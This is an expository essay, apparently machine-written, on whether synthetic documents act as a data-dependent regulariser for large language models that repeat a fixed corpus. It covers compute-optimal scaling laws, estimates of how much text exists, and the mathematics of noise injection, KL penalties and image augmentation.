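# Synthetic data as data-dependent regularisation, and whether models trained on fixed corpora are undertrained

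## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In work on language models, synthetic data is text that a model writes and that developers then use for training. It has drawn attention because the computing power available for training grows much faster than the stock of human writing. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral dissertation in statistics at Stanford, Yang (2026) proposed that the largest language models will run short of text, and that documents a model synthesises from its existing corpus can help even though they contain nothing new. They help by acting as a regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Yang compared this to the practice in computer vision of training on cropped and flipped copies of photographs.

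### How pretraining works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Pretraining is the long first stage of setting them. Software splits the training text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The loss is the average of these penalties. A loss of 3 amounts to about as much uncertainty as a choice among twenty equally likely tokens.

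After each batch of text, the program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody has to label the text, since the next token always serves as the answer. Almost any text can therefore be used for training, so developers turned to the web for it.

An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. A developer with plenty of text doesn't need to complete even one. A fixed corpus is a set of human-written documents that nobody can enlarge with new text, so after the first epoch, further training on human writing requires repeating the same documents. The compute used in training rises with the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed, including repeats, so processing a token for the tenth time takes as much compute as processing it for the first.

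### Memorising and generalising

Addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2, is a toy task with 144 possible sums. Suppose a small network trains on 100 of them for many epochs, while the other 44 are held out for testing. The network can bring its training loss close to zero in two ways. It can store 100 separate answers, or it can learn the rule. The training loss looks the same in both cases, but the rule also works on the 44 held-out sums, which the stored answers don't cover.

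The lookup table can do worse than a blind guess. Spreading probability evenly over the twelve answers gives a loss of about 2.5. A network that is confident on the sums it has memorised may be just as confident on the hidden ones, and if it gives the right answer to a hidden sum a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that sum is 6.9. So the loss on hidden examples can rise while the training loss keeps falling. This is called overfitting, and it is why researchers measure loss on held-out text, which the model has never trained on.

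Real networks behave like this on clock arithmetic. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes two families of solution to such tasks. Networks learn the memorising solutions quickly and the generalising ones slowly. The memorising solutions are less efficient, meaning that they need larger weights to reach the same confidence.

A regulariser can make use of this. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights towards zero at a set rate, so that a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The shrinking harms a lookup table that needs large weights more than it harms a compact rule. In *Grokking* (2022), on a small algorithmic task, weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most other interventions. Weight decay can't fully explain why networks find the rule, since they sometimes find it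 without weight decay, only more slowly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay made language models slightly worse at every budget when they saw each text once, but greatly reduced overfitting when the text repeated.

Data augmentation instead trains the model on altered copies of the data alongside the originals. In the clock example, one could include 5 + 9 wherever the training set has 9 + 5. The lookup table then has more entries to store, while the rule is no harder than before. This requires knowing that order does not matter in addition, since reversing subtractions and keeping their answers would fill the training set with errors. Similarly, a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d".

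Few alterations to text are as safe as flipping a photo of a cat, which still shows a cat afterwards. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried some crude ones, such as masking tokens, replacing random tokens with others and predicting the text from right to left. Each delayed overfitting and lowered held-out loss when models trained for many epochs on one corpus, and replacing random tokens worked best of the single methods. A synthesised document is a far more elaborate alteration, because a model writes it from documents in the corpus.

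### The argument in five premises

Yang's argument takes up two paragraphs of the dissertation. Set out in order, it runs as follows.

1. Compute-optimal training, the split between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, needs text in proportion to model size.
2. The supply of good text does not grow to match.
3. So, as models go on growing, the largest will be severely undertrained, "not for lack of compute, but for lack of data".
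4. Documents that a model synthesises from its own corpus regularise training without adding information to it.
5. So synthesised documents suit the training of very large models on fixed corpora.

The first premise comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which found that the number of training tokens should double whenever model size doubles. For the fixed-data regime, Yang relied on *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

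The third premise follows from the first two only if developers keep enlarging their models after the supply of text stops keeping pace. A developer short of text could instead build a smaller model or use the computation elsewhere, but Yang took it for granted that models would keep growing.

The argument also needs a step between the third premise and the conclusion, because a regulariser does not in itself fix a shortage of text. The missing step is that a developer who has run out of fresh text repeats the corpus, and the model starts to overfit, which a regulariser can reduce. Yang took this step from Kim and colleagues, who found that standard training on a fixed corpus overfits and that the best weight decay is then about thirty times the usual value. If large models could train repeatedly on the same text without overfitting, the fourth premise might be true but still of little use.

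The fourth premise is the original one. Yang had in mind Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, a method from an earlier chapter. A model learns from pairs of related documents to write one given the other, and then writes new documents for training. It might turn a research paper into a coding tutorial, or a novel into a critical essay. Yang describes ordinary pretraining as learning the marginal distribution of documents, meaning how probable each document is by itself. The synthesised documents also bring in conditional distributions, meaning how probable one document is given another on a related subject. The corpus already contained those relations, but ordinary training handles documents one at a time and has no direct way to use them.

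The phrase "without adding information" in this premise is accurate only if the model that writes the documents has learned from nothing but the same corpus. An earlier chapter of the dissertation used GPT-4, a much stronger outside model, to expand a small set of books, and such documents can contain information GPT-4 learned elsewhere. Yang ruled out any outside teacher for the bootstrapped method. Many other uses of synthetic text have no such restriction, so their successes are weaker evidence for this argument than they appear.

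The claim also rests on a comparison with vision. A person decides in advance that flipping a photograph is harmless, whereas how a synthesised document changes its source depends on what the model has learned from the corpus. This makes synthetic data a data-dependent regulariser, meaning that its form is computed from the training data. The risk is that if the model has learned a false connection between documents, its synthesised text will repeat it, and no one has judged the change harmless beforehand, as someone did with the flipped photograph.

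### What "undertrained" means

The meaning of "undertrained" has shifted since the word came into use. When Hoffmann and colleagues called the large models of 2022 "significantly undertrained", they meant models such as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same computation they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. Text was not scarce, since all the training runs in the analysis covered less than one epoch. Gopher was too large for the computation used to train it, and the remedy was to train a smaller model on more of the available text.

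Current usage still follows that standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes Gopher and GPT-3, trained on between one and two tokens per parameter, as undertrained, and Chinchilla, trained on twenty, as compute-optimal. Developers deliberately train small models on far more than twenty tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of around 2,000. The prediction of undertraining therefore applies to the largest models, not to language models in general.

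For Yang's purposes, "undertrained" has to mean that a model has trained on fewer distinct tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. A model can be undertrained in this sense and also overfit, because it can train on the same tokens many times.

Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on a corpus of 200 million tokens, a thirtieth of the roughly 6 billion it would need at twenty tokens per parameter. With the usual weight decay, loss on held-out text was lowest after eight epochs, or 1.6 billion tokens counting repeats. Further epochs kept lowering the loss on the training text but raised it on held-out text. The model therefore began to overfit well before it had processed 6 billion tokens.

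Researchers measure a model's shortage of text against a standard that assumes one particular way of training on mostly fresh text. How much more the model could learn from the text it has is a separate question, and the answer depends on the training method. Researchers express this potential gain as data efficiency, the factor by which a baseline's corpus would have to grow for the baseline to match a better method. On the same 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues estimated a factor of about five for their best combination of methods, none of which used rewritten documents.

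In the talk *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang estimated that a thirteen-year-old has processed about 100 million tokens of text, half the size of that small corpus. The comparison with models is loose, because a child also has eyes, hands and people to talk to, but it still makes it hard to believe that models trained with present methods learn everything a learner could from a text.

### What would count as evidence

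The passage on regularisation appears under "Future work" in the dissertation's closing chapter, which Yang called "a position piece". The earlier chapters report experiments. This one offers an interpretation of one of them and proposes using its method at a scale the dissertation did not test. Yang called the method "a promising approach" for very large models, which is a weaker claim than calling it the best one. Heavier weight decay, random token replacement and averaging several models are alternative ways to regularise, and a real shortage of text would strengthen the case for all of these methods, including Yang's.

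The premises are open to different kinds of test:

- **Arithmetic from scaling laws and text supply** bears on the first three premises: how much text large models need, how much there is, and when the one overtakes the other. It has no bearing on whether synthesised documents help.
- **Statistical theory** bears on the fourth, by working out when extra examples act as a penalty on the model and when text without new information can still improve it. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, for instance, derived a best ratio of synthetic to real data that depends on how far apart the two distributions lie. On their analysis synthetic data is a regulariser that a developer can overdose.
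- **Controlled training experiments** bear on the fourth and fifth premises. They can hold the corpus and the computation fixed and set synthesised documents against plain repetition or against stronger weight decay. Their weakness is size, because the argument is about the largest models and few people can afford to train one of those twice.
- **Published training runs** bear on the third premise, since they record how many tokens the largest models trained on and how much of that text was synthetic. They seldom isolate the effect of any one ingredient, so they are a poor guide to whether the synthetic part worked as a regulariser or in some other way.

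## How much text compute-optimal training needs, and how much exists

Whether the largest models will run short of text depends on how many tokens compute-optimal training needs at a given model size and how much usable text people have written. Published ranges for both span roughly a factor of ten.

### The law and the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

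L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still incur, because even someone who knew everything about a language could not always guess the next word. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Both exponents are close to a third, so halving either term takes about seven times as many parameters or tokens.

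Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, six for each parameter and token. With C fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula leaves a function of N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the size term and the data term are equal once each is multiplied by its exponent. If the data term is too large, a smaller model trained on more tokens would do better for the same computation. Solving for N and D gives

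N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

When α and β are nearly equal, both exponents of C are close to one half. With a hundred times the computation, the optimal model is then about ten times as large and trained on about ten times as many tokens. Yang's first premise relies on this proportional growth.

### Estimating the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training tokens. First, they trained each of a set of model sizes for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Third, they fitted the formula to all the runs. The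 three methods estimated that the optimal model size grows as C to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively.

Kaplan and colleagues had estimated in 2020 that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73, which would mean spending most new computation on larger models and little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement with their own result to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which normally shrinks over a run. The earlier work used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so the losses it measured partway through made shorter training look less effective than it was. The later paper *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Hoffmann and colleagues' result as reproduced and robust to sizable perturbations.

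The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the same work. By its estimates, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion needs 216.2 trillion.

The fitted formula, however, implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with this rule. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by refitting the formula to 240 of the original runs. They recovered these runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot.

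| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original fitting program averaged its errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best constants. One of the original lead authors confirmed the mistake. With the corrected constants, the formula agrees with the rule of 20.

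At the sizes Yang had in mind, the correction greatly reduces the estimated amount of text needed. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the original constants imply a need for about 1,700 trillion tokens, and the corrected ones about 144 trillion. Calculating the coming shortage from the original constants therefore overstates it more than tenfold.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 operations or more. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, that is 40 to 400 trillion tokens. The largest model in the original experiments was about 600 times smaller than this. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results at high compute budgets, which suggested that they might still be overestimating the best model size and so underestimating the text each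 parameter needs. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work on the DeepSeek models in which better text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

### A worked shortfall

The first row of this table gives the result, under the corrected constants, for a developer who has 30 trillion tokens and wants to train a model with 10 trillion parameters. The other rows show the effect of more text, a different split or a smaller model.

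| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Size term | Data term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^27 | 0.0145 | 0.0245 | 1.856 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 | 0.0145 | 0.0122 | 1.844 |
| 4.5 trillion | 67 trillion | 1.8 × 10^27 | 0.0192 | 0.0183 | 1.855 |
| 1.9 trillion | 30 trillion | 3.5 × 10^26 | 0.0258 | 0.0245 | 1.867 |

On 30 trillion tokens the data term is 1.7 times the size term, so the amount of text limits the model more than its size does. With 200 trillion tokens the data term halves and drops below the size term. The loss falls by 0.012, nearly a third of the original 0.039 gap between the model and a perfect predictor. The formula does not predict how much a difference of that size would matter to a model's abilities.

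The run on 200 trillion tokens also uses almost seven times the computation, so the comparison mixes the effects of more text and more computation. The third row holds computation fixed and shows the best split, 4.5 trillion parameters on 67 trillion tokens, which lowers the loss by only 0.0016 relative to the undertrained model. With enough text, a developer could match the undertrained model using about a fifth less computation. Three tokens per parameter is far below the rule of 20, but the penalty under this law is modest. Yang's phrase "severely undertrained" therefore fits the ratio of tokens to parameters better than it fits the predicted loss.

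Under the law, increasing N while D is fixed always lowers the loss, because the size term shrinks and the data term stays the same. The loss falls towards a floor of E + B/D^β, which is 1.842 for 30 trillion tokens. A developer who has run out of text but has spare compute would therefore still gain by enlarging the model, as comparing the last row with the first shows.

These gains take more and more computation, though. Doubling the model from 10 to 20 trillion parameters would lower the loss by 0.0031, while doubling the text would lower it by 0.0055 with the same extra computation. To match the run on 200 trillion tokens without new text, the model would need about 2,100 trillion parameters and 32 times that run's computation.

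Making a compute-optimal model infinitely large, without adding text, would improve it as much as multiplying its computation by about 56 and increasing the text to match. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI. In their toy calculation with 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model alone improved it as much as up to 100 times more computation would, and then the gains levelled off.

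These small differences in loss should be treated with caution because they depend on the estimates of B and β, and B is uncertain by more than half its value. The standard error of E is 0.03, which is larger than any gap in the table, but E cancels when one run is compared with another.

### How much text people have written

The supply estimate comes from the full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first posted in 2022 and rewrote with new methods in 2024. They used the size of Google's index as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines reach. The index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. When they let each input vary over its range, the median estimate was 510 trillion, with a range from 130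 to 2,100 trillion.

They also estimated the size of the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, from the number of people online. Internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling that by the number of users in each year and adding up the years gave 3,100 trillion tokens. By comparison, Common Crawl, the free archive from which most open training sets derive, holds about 130 trillion.

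Much of this is spam, boilerplate or otherwise poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from experiments with models trained on filtered web text that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much harm to performance. In one experiment, the rest of the text helped no more than repeating the best tenth. Villalobos and colleagues then multiplied the stock by at most five, because a model can benefit from training on the same text more than once. This gave an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

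That headline number allows for repetition, so it isn't comparable with the definition of undertraining used here, which counts distinct tokens. Without that allowance, 10 to 40 per cent of the indexed web is about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. The same fraction of Common Crawl, which a developer can download, is 13 to 52 trillion, so the 30 trillion in the worked example is a realistic corpus size.

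At 20 tokens per parameter, filtered Common Crawl has enough text to train a model with somewhere between 0.65 and 2.6 trillion parameters. The filtered indexed web has enough for one with between 2.5 and 10 trillion, so a 10-trillion-parameter model would need all of it even if the highest estimate were correct.

Forecasts of when developers will run out of text have changed with the definition of high-quality text. The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, because it assumed that books and scientific papers had to make up about half the training mixture. Carefully filtered web pages later proved better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it again.

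The revised forecast is that a single training run will use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, which at 20 tokens per parameter means roughly 20 trillion parameters and 400 trillion tokens. Training on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter would bring the date forward to 2027.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, broadly agreed with this picture. It found that general-purpose training sets had recently grown 2.7-fold a year and concluded that human-written text might run out by 2030. It did not expect data as a whole to run out, partly because developers can use computation to generate material from which models learn to reason. Unlike Yang's remedy, this one does not depend on regularisation.

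### How fast the gap opens

Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of 1.03 times a year for web text and 4 times a year for pretraining compute. Under the Hoffmann law, the need for text grows roughly as the square root of compute, so it doubles each year. The ratio of text needed to text available therefore grows by a factor of about 1.94 a year, or tenfold in three and a half years. This is slower than the factor of 3.9 by which compute outgrows web text each year, because only part of the added compute goes into training on more tokens.

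The result barely depends on how fast the web grows. Villalobos and colleagues considered growth rates from zero to 10 per cent a year, and even at 10 per cent the gap widens 1.8-fold each year. The result depends much more on the exponents for splitting computation between model size and text. If Kaplan and colleagues had been right about the best split, fourfold annual growth in computation would raise the need for text by only 45 per cent a year.

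Training compute may be growing slightly faster than Kim and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it grows fivefold a year for frontier language models, which would widen the gap 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If all of those operations had gone into compute-optimal pretraining of a dense model, one that uses every parameter for every token, the model would have needed roughly 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens.

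The amount of text needed at that scale is therefore within the range for filtered Common Crawl and below the range for the filtered index. If the amount needed doubles every year, it will pass the top of the index's range, 200 trillion tokens, about two and a half years after such a run. The estimate of the computation is an outsider's and could be well off, but the text needed grows with the square root of computation, so a fivefold error in computation changes the amount of text by a factor of only 2.2.

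### From short supply to undertrained models

When the need for text doubles every year, a source that triples the supply postpones the shortage by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues calculated this delay for private text. They estimated that social media platforms and messaging services each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that adding a high estimate for the indexed web would bring the total to 3,000 trillion. They doubted that developers could use much of the private text, because training on private messages would gravely violate privacy, social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and competing companies own different parts of it.

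Google's index includes other languages, so the estimates already count them, and a developer who wants mainly English text has a smaller stock than the estimates suggest. If each image and each second of video counts as 30 tokens, images come to about 300 trillion tokens and video to about 1,350 trillion. Even if all of this were as useful as text for learning language, it would delay running out of data by little more than two years.

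Paying people to write more could expand a fixed corpus. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

The model's design affects the calculation more than any of these sources does. Many large models are sparse, meaning each token uses only some of the parameters. Suppose a sparse model has 10 trillion parameters, each token uses 500 billion of them, and the model is trained on 30 trillion tokens. That is 3 tokens per parameter if all the parameters are counted, and 60 if only the number each token uses is counted. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model is badly undertrained on the first count and has had three times the text it needs on the second.

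Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models, so it doesn't show whether to count all of a sparse model's parameters or only those each token uses. They noted that sparse designs give a large effective size for relatively little computation, though the benefit seemed to shrink in very large models. Yang therefore needs to specify which parameters count in the forecast for "ultra-large models". If the number each token uses is the better guide, a sparse model could reach 10 trillion total parameters on text that developers already have.

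The law also may not apply once developers run short of text and repeat it, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it only to runs that stayed within one epoch. In those runs D counted only fresh tokens, so they could use the training loss to estimate the loss on unseen text. That estimate doesn't work when the model has already trained on the text.

Small experiments already contradict the Hoffmann formula when training data is repeated. Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on 200 million tokens with ordinary weight decay, tuning the number of epochs for each model size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters ended with a higher loss than one with 600 million. The formula cannot produce this result with any positive constants, because its predicted loss always falls as parameters increase. The larger model did better again with stronger weight decay, so the reversal came from overfitting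 rather than size itself.

Stronger regularisation does not rescue the formula, however. Because it adds the size term and the data term separately, the cost of having less text should be the same for every model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with five model sizes and four corpora, tuning the weight decay and the number of epochs for each combination. The cost of having less text rose with model size. They proposed a law that ties size and text together, with U for the number of distinct tokens:

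L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here the terms for parameters and text are in the same bracket, so whichever is scarcer dominates the loss, and ρ sets how sharp the transition is between the two limits. Xu and colleagues fitted each law to the three smaller corpora and used it to predict the losses on the largest. The typical error was 0.006 for their law and 0.031 for the Hoffmann form. Their law also fitted the results of Kim and colleagues better.

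If the pattern holds at scale, it helps Yang's case. Large models would lose more from a shortage of text than in the worked example, and extra parameters would do less to make up for it. The example would then probably overstate the advantage of the 10-trillion-parameter model over the smaller one trained on the same 30 trillion tokens.

But Xu and colleagues tested only up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million distinct tokens, and 30 trillion tokens is 75,000 times as much text. Extrapolated to that amount, their fitted law predicts a loss of about 0.93 for an infinitely large model, which is half of 1.84, the lowest loss possible under the corrected Hoffmann law. The two groups used different text, so their losses are not strictly comparable, but a disagreement that large gives reason to distrust any precise forecast of how much worse a frontier model would perform if it repeated its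 corpus.

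## Why adding altered copies of the data works like a penalty

A developer who repeats a corpus needs some way to limit overfitting, however large the shortage of text turns out to be. Yang's fourth premise is that synthesised documents provide one. Some simple algebra about noise explains why extra training text can have the same effect as weight decay, which only shrinks the weights.

### Noise on the inputs

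Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of inputs x. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the prediction w·x. The usual loss is the squared error, (y − w·x)², averaged over the training examples. Suppose that whenever an example comes up in training, the program adds fresh random noise ε to its inputs and leaves y alone. The noise has mean zero and variance σ², and the noise on one input is independent of the noise on the others. The squared error becomes

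(y − w·x − w·ε)² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. The last term averages to σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. So

average loss with noise = loss without noise + σ²‖w‖²

The added term is the standard form of weight decay, because it pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. For example, with an input of 3, a weight of 2 and a target of 7, the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 1. If the noise added to the input is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, the predictions are 7 and 5, the squared errors are 0 and 4, and their average is 2. The formula gives 1 + 0.25 × 4, which is also 2.

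Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the penalty for linear regression, where it is exact. They credit Christopher Bishop, who showed in 1995 that a similar penalty appears in other models when the noise is small. Bishop approximated the effect of the noise with a Taylor expansion, as *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) recounts. For a network that already fits its training examples, the penalty depends on how steeply the output changes with the inputs. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) concludes that training with noise therefore favours functions that are flat around each training point. A lookup table that gives a confident answer at one point and a different one close by has steep slopes, so it incurs a large penalty.

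The derivation assumes an average over infinitely many noisy copies of the data. A model that trains on only one noisy copy of each example can memorise the copy along with the original. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) studied a simplified network and found that adding noise became equivalent to a weighted version of this penalty as the number of noisy copies tended to infinity. A finite set of synthesised documents has the same limitation, since a model can overfit those too.

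### Letting the data set the penalty

The noise can differ between inputs. If its covariance matrix is Σ, which records how much each input varies and which inputs vary together, the last term averages to wᵀΣw instead. If a developer estimates Σ from data, the penalty is a data-dependent regulariser.

Suppose two thermometers hang in one room, and a model has to predict the temperature from their readings. Repeated readings at a steady temperature show that the first fluctuates with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.25. With noise to match, the penalty is

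4w₁² + 0.25w₂²

so a given weight costs sixteen times as much on the first thermometer as on the second. If both thermometers happened to read correctly throughout the training set, any two weights that add up to 1 fit it perfectly. Among those pairs, weight decay prefers one half each, because it treats both weights alike. The data-dependent penalty prefers 1/17 for the unsteady thermometer and 16/17 for the steady one. It charges that pair 0.24, against 1.06 for the even split.

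Nobody had to decide in advance which thermometer to distrust, but the result is only as good as the estimate of Σ. If the developer had collected the repeated readings while the room was warming up, the spread of those readings would have included real changes in temperature, and the penalty would have reduced the model's use of the signal it needed.

Wager and colleagues showed that dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero during training, acts like a data-dependent penalty. For logistic regression, their approximation to the penalty on each weight grows with how often its input is active and how unsure the predictions are when it is. The penalty is therefore small for an input that is rare but decisive. In a simulation with 50 rare, useful inputs and 1,000 useless ones, a classifier trained with dropout was right on 73 per cent of the test examples containing useful inputs, compared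 with 66 per cent for one trained with ordinary weight decay. Over all test examples, the gap was only two percentage points. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the labels, they could also compute it from unlabelled film reviews, and doing so improved a classifier of film reviews.

### The penalty in a language model

Synthesised text changes far more than a few numbers, so the algebra for noise does not apply directly. The language-modelling loss gives a similar result without approximation.

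Let q be the probability distribution of the documents that a synthesiser writes, and m the distribution that the model in training assigns to documents. The model's average loss on synthesised text splits into two parts:

average of −ln m = average of −ln q + average of ln(q/m)

with all three averages taken over documents drawn from q. The first part on the right is the entropy of the synthesiser's output, which stays constant as long as the synthesiser does not change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to m, written KL(q‖m). It measures how much worse the model predicts synthesised text than the synthesiser's own probabilities would, and is zero only if the two distributions match. If synthesised text has weight λ relative to real text, the training objective is therefore

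loss on real text + λ × KL(q‖m) + a constant

Adding synthesised text to the training data amounts to adding a penalty for differences between the model's predictions and the synthesiser's. As with the noise, this is exact only with an unlimited supply of synthesised text, and a finite set of documents approximates it.

The weight λ on the synthesised loss is the ratio of synthesised to real tokens. If 62.5 per cent of training tokens are real and 37.5 per cent synthesised, the average loss per token is 0.625 times the real loss plus 0.375 times the synthesised loss. Dividing by 0.625 gives the real loss plus 0.6 times the synthesised loss, so λ = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6.

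The penalty in Yang's method depends on the corpus in two ways. The synthesiser writes each new document from a real one, so q is an average over the documents in the corpus:

q(x) = (1/n) × [s(x | d₁) + … + s(x | dₙ)]

Here d₁ to dₙ are the real documents, and s(x | d) is the probability that the synthesiser writes x when given d. The documents come from the corpus, and the synthesiser also learned from the corpus how to write from them. By contrast, label smoothing, an older regulariser, pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities for all tokens, whatever the corpus contains.

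Suppose a phrase occurs only once in the corpus, followed by a certain word. Training on the real text alone pushes the model's probability for that word towards 1. If the synthesiser gives the word a probability of 0.7 and an alternative 0.2, the probabilities that minimise the combined loss at λ = 0.6 are about 0.89 for the word and 0.075 for the alternative. When the alternative appears in held-out text, the loss is 2.6, compared with 6.9 for a model that memorised the original and gave the alternative a probability of 0.001.

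This derivation gives a precise meaning to Yang's description of synthetic data as a data-dependent regulariser, but it does not show that the regulariser helps. It holds for any q, so random strings of letters would also add a KL penalty, as would fresh human writing, which is not normally called a regulariser. Whether the penalty helps depends on how close q is to the distribution of real text.

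### Cropping, flipping and changing colours

Computer vision researchers have long altered training images in ways that leave their labels correct. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used such alterations to train AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. They cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from images of 256 by 256 and mirrored some of them, which multiplied the number of possible training images by 2,048. They reported that the network overfitted badly without this. They also shifted each image's colours at random, which cut the error rate by more than one percentage point.

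The colour shifts were already data-dependent. As in the thermometer example, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton estimated a covariance, measuring how the red, green and blue values varied together across the training images. They then made larger shifts in the directions that varied most. This makes the contrast between fixed alterations in vision and data-dependent ones in text less sharp, although a person still decided that colour was safe to change.

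Noise is not the best account of why a flip helps, because a mirrored photograph is not a slightly blurred version of the original. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) explained it through averaging. They assumed that an altered image is exactly as probable as the original, as would be true if cats faced left and right equally often. For any quantity f computed from an image X, let f̄ be its average over all the altered versions of X. Then f̄ has the same mean as f, and

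variance of f = variance of f̄ + average variance of f among versions of the same image

Replacing f by f̄ removes the last term and changes nothing else on average. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same split to the loss. Training on all versions removes the part of the loss's variance that comes from which version the camera happened to record, so the model has less chance variation to fit.

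Chen, Dobriban and Lee checked this on a simple problem, estimating 100 averages from noisy measurements when the list of averages reads the same backwards. Combining each measurement with the one in the mirrored position halved the squared error. In an experiment with photographs, training on flipped and cropped copies raised a network's accuracy, especially when only half the training data was used.

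When the symmetry is exact, as with flips, this reduction in variance brings no bias. Chen, Dobriban and Lee treat flips as fundamentally different from random noise, which always distorts the data to some extent. When the symmetry is only approximate, their results include a bias that can grow with the distance between the original and altered distributions, so augmentation can do harm.

The theorem also requires that every alteration can be undone, as flipping an image a second time restores the original. Nobody can reliably recover a research paper from a tutorial based on it, so the theorem does not cover synthesised documents. The trade-off between bias and variance still applies to them.

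### Learned alterations in vision

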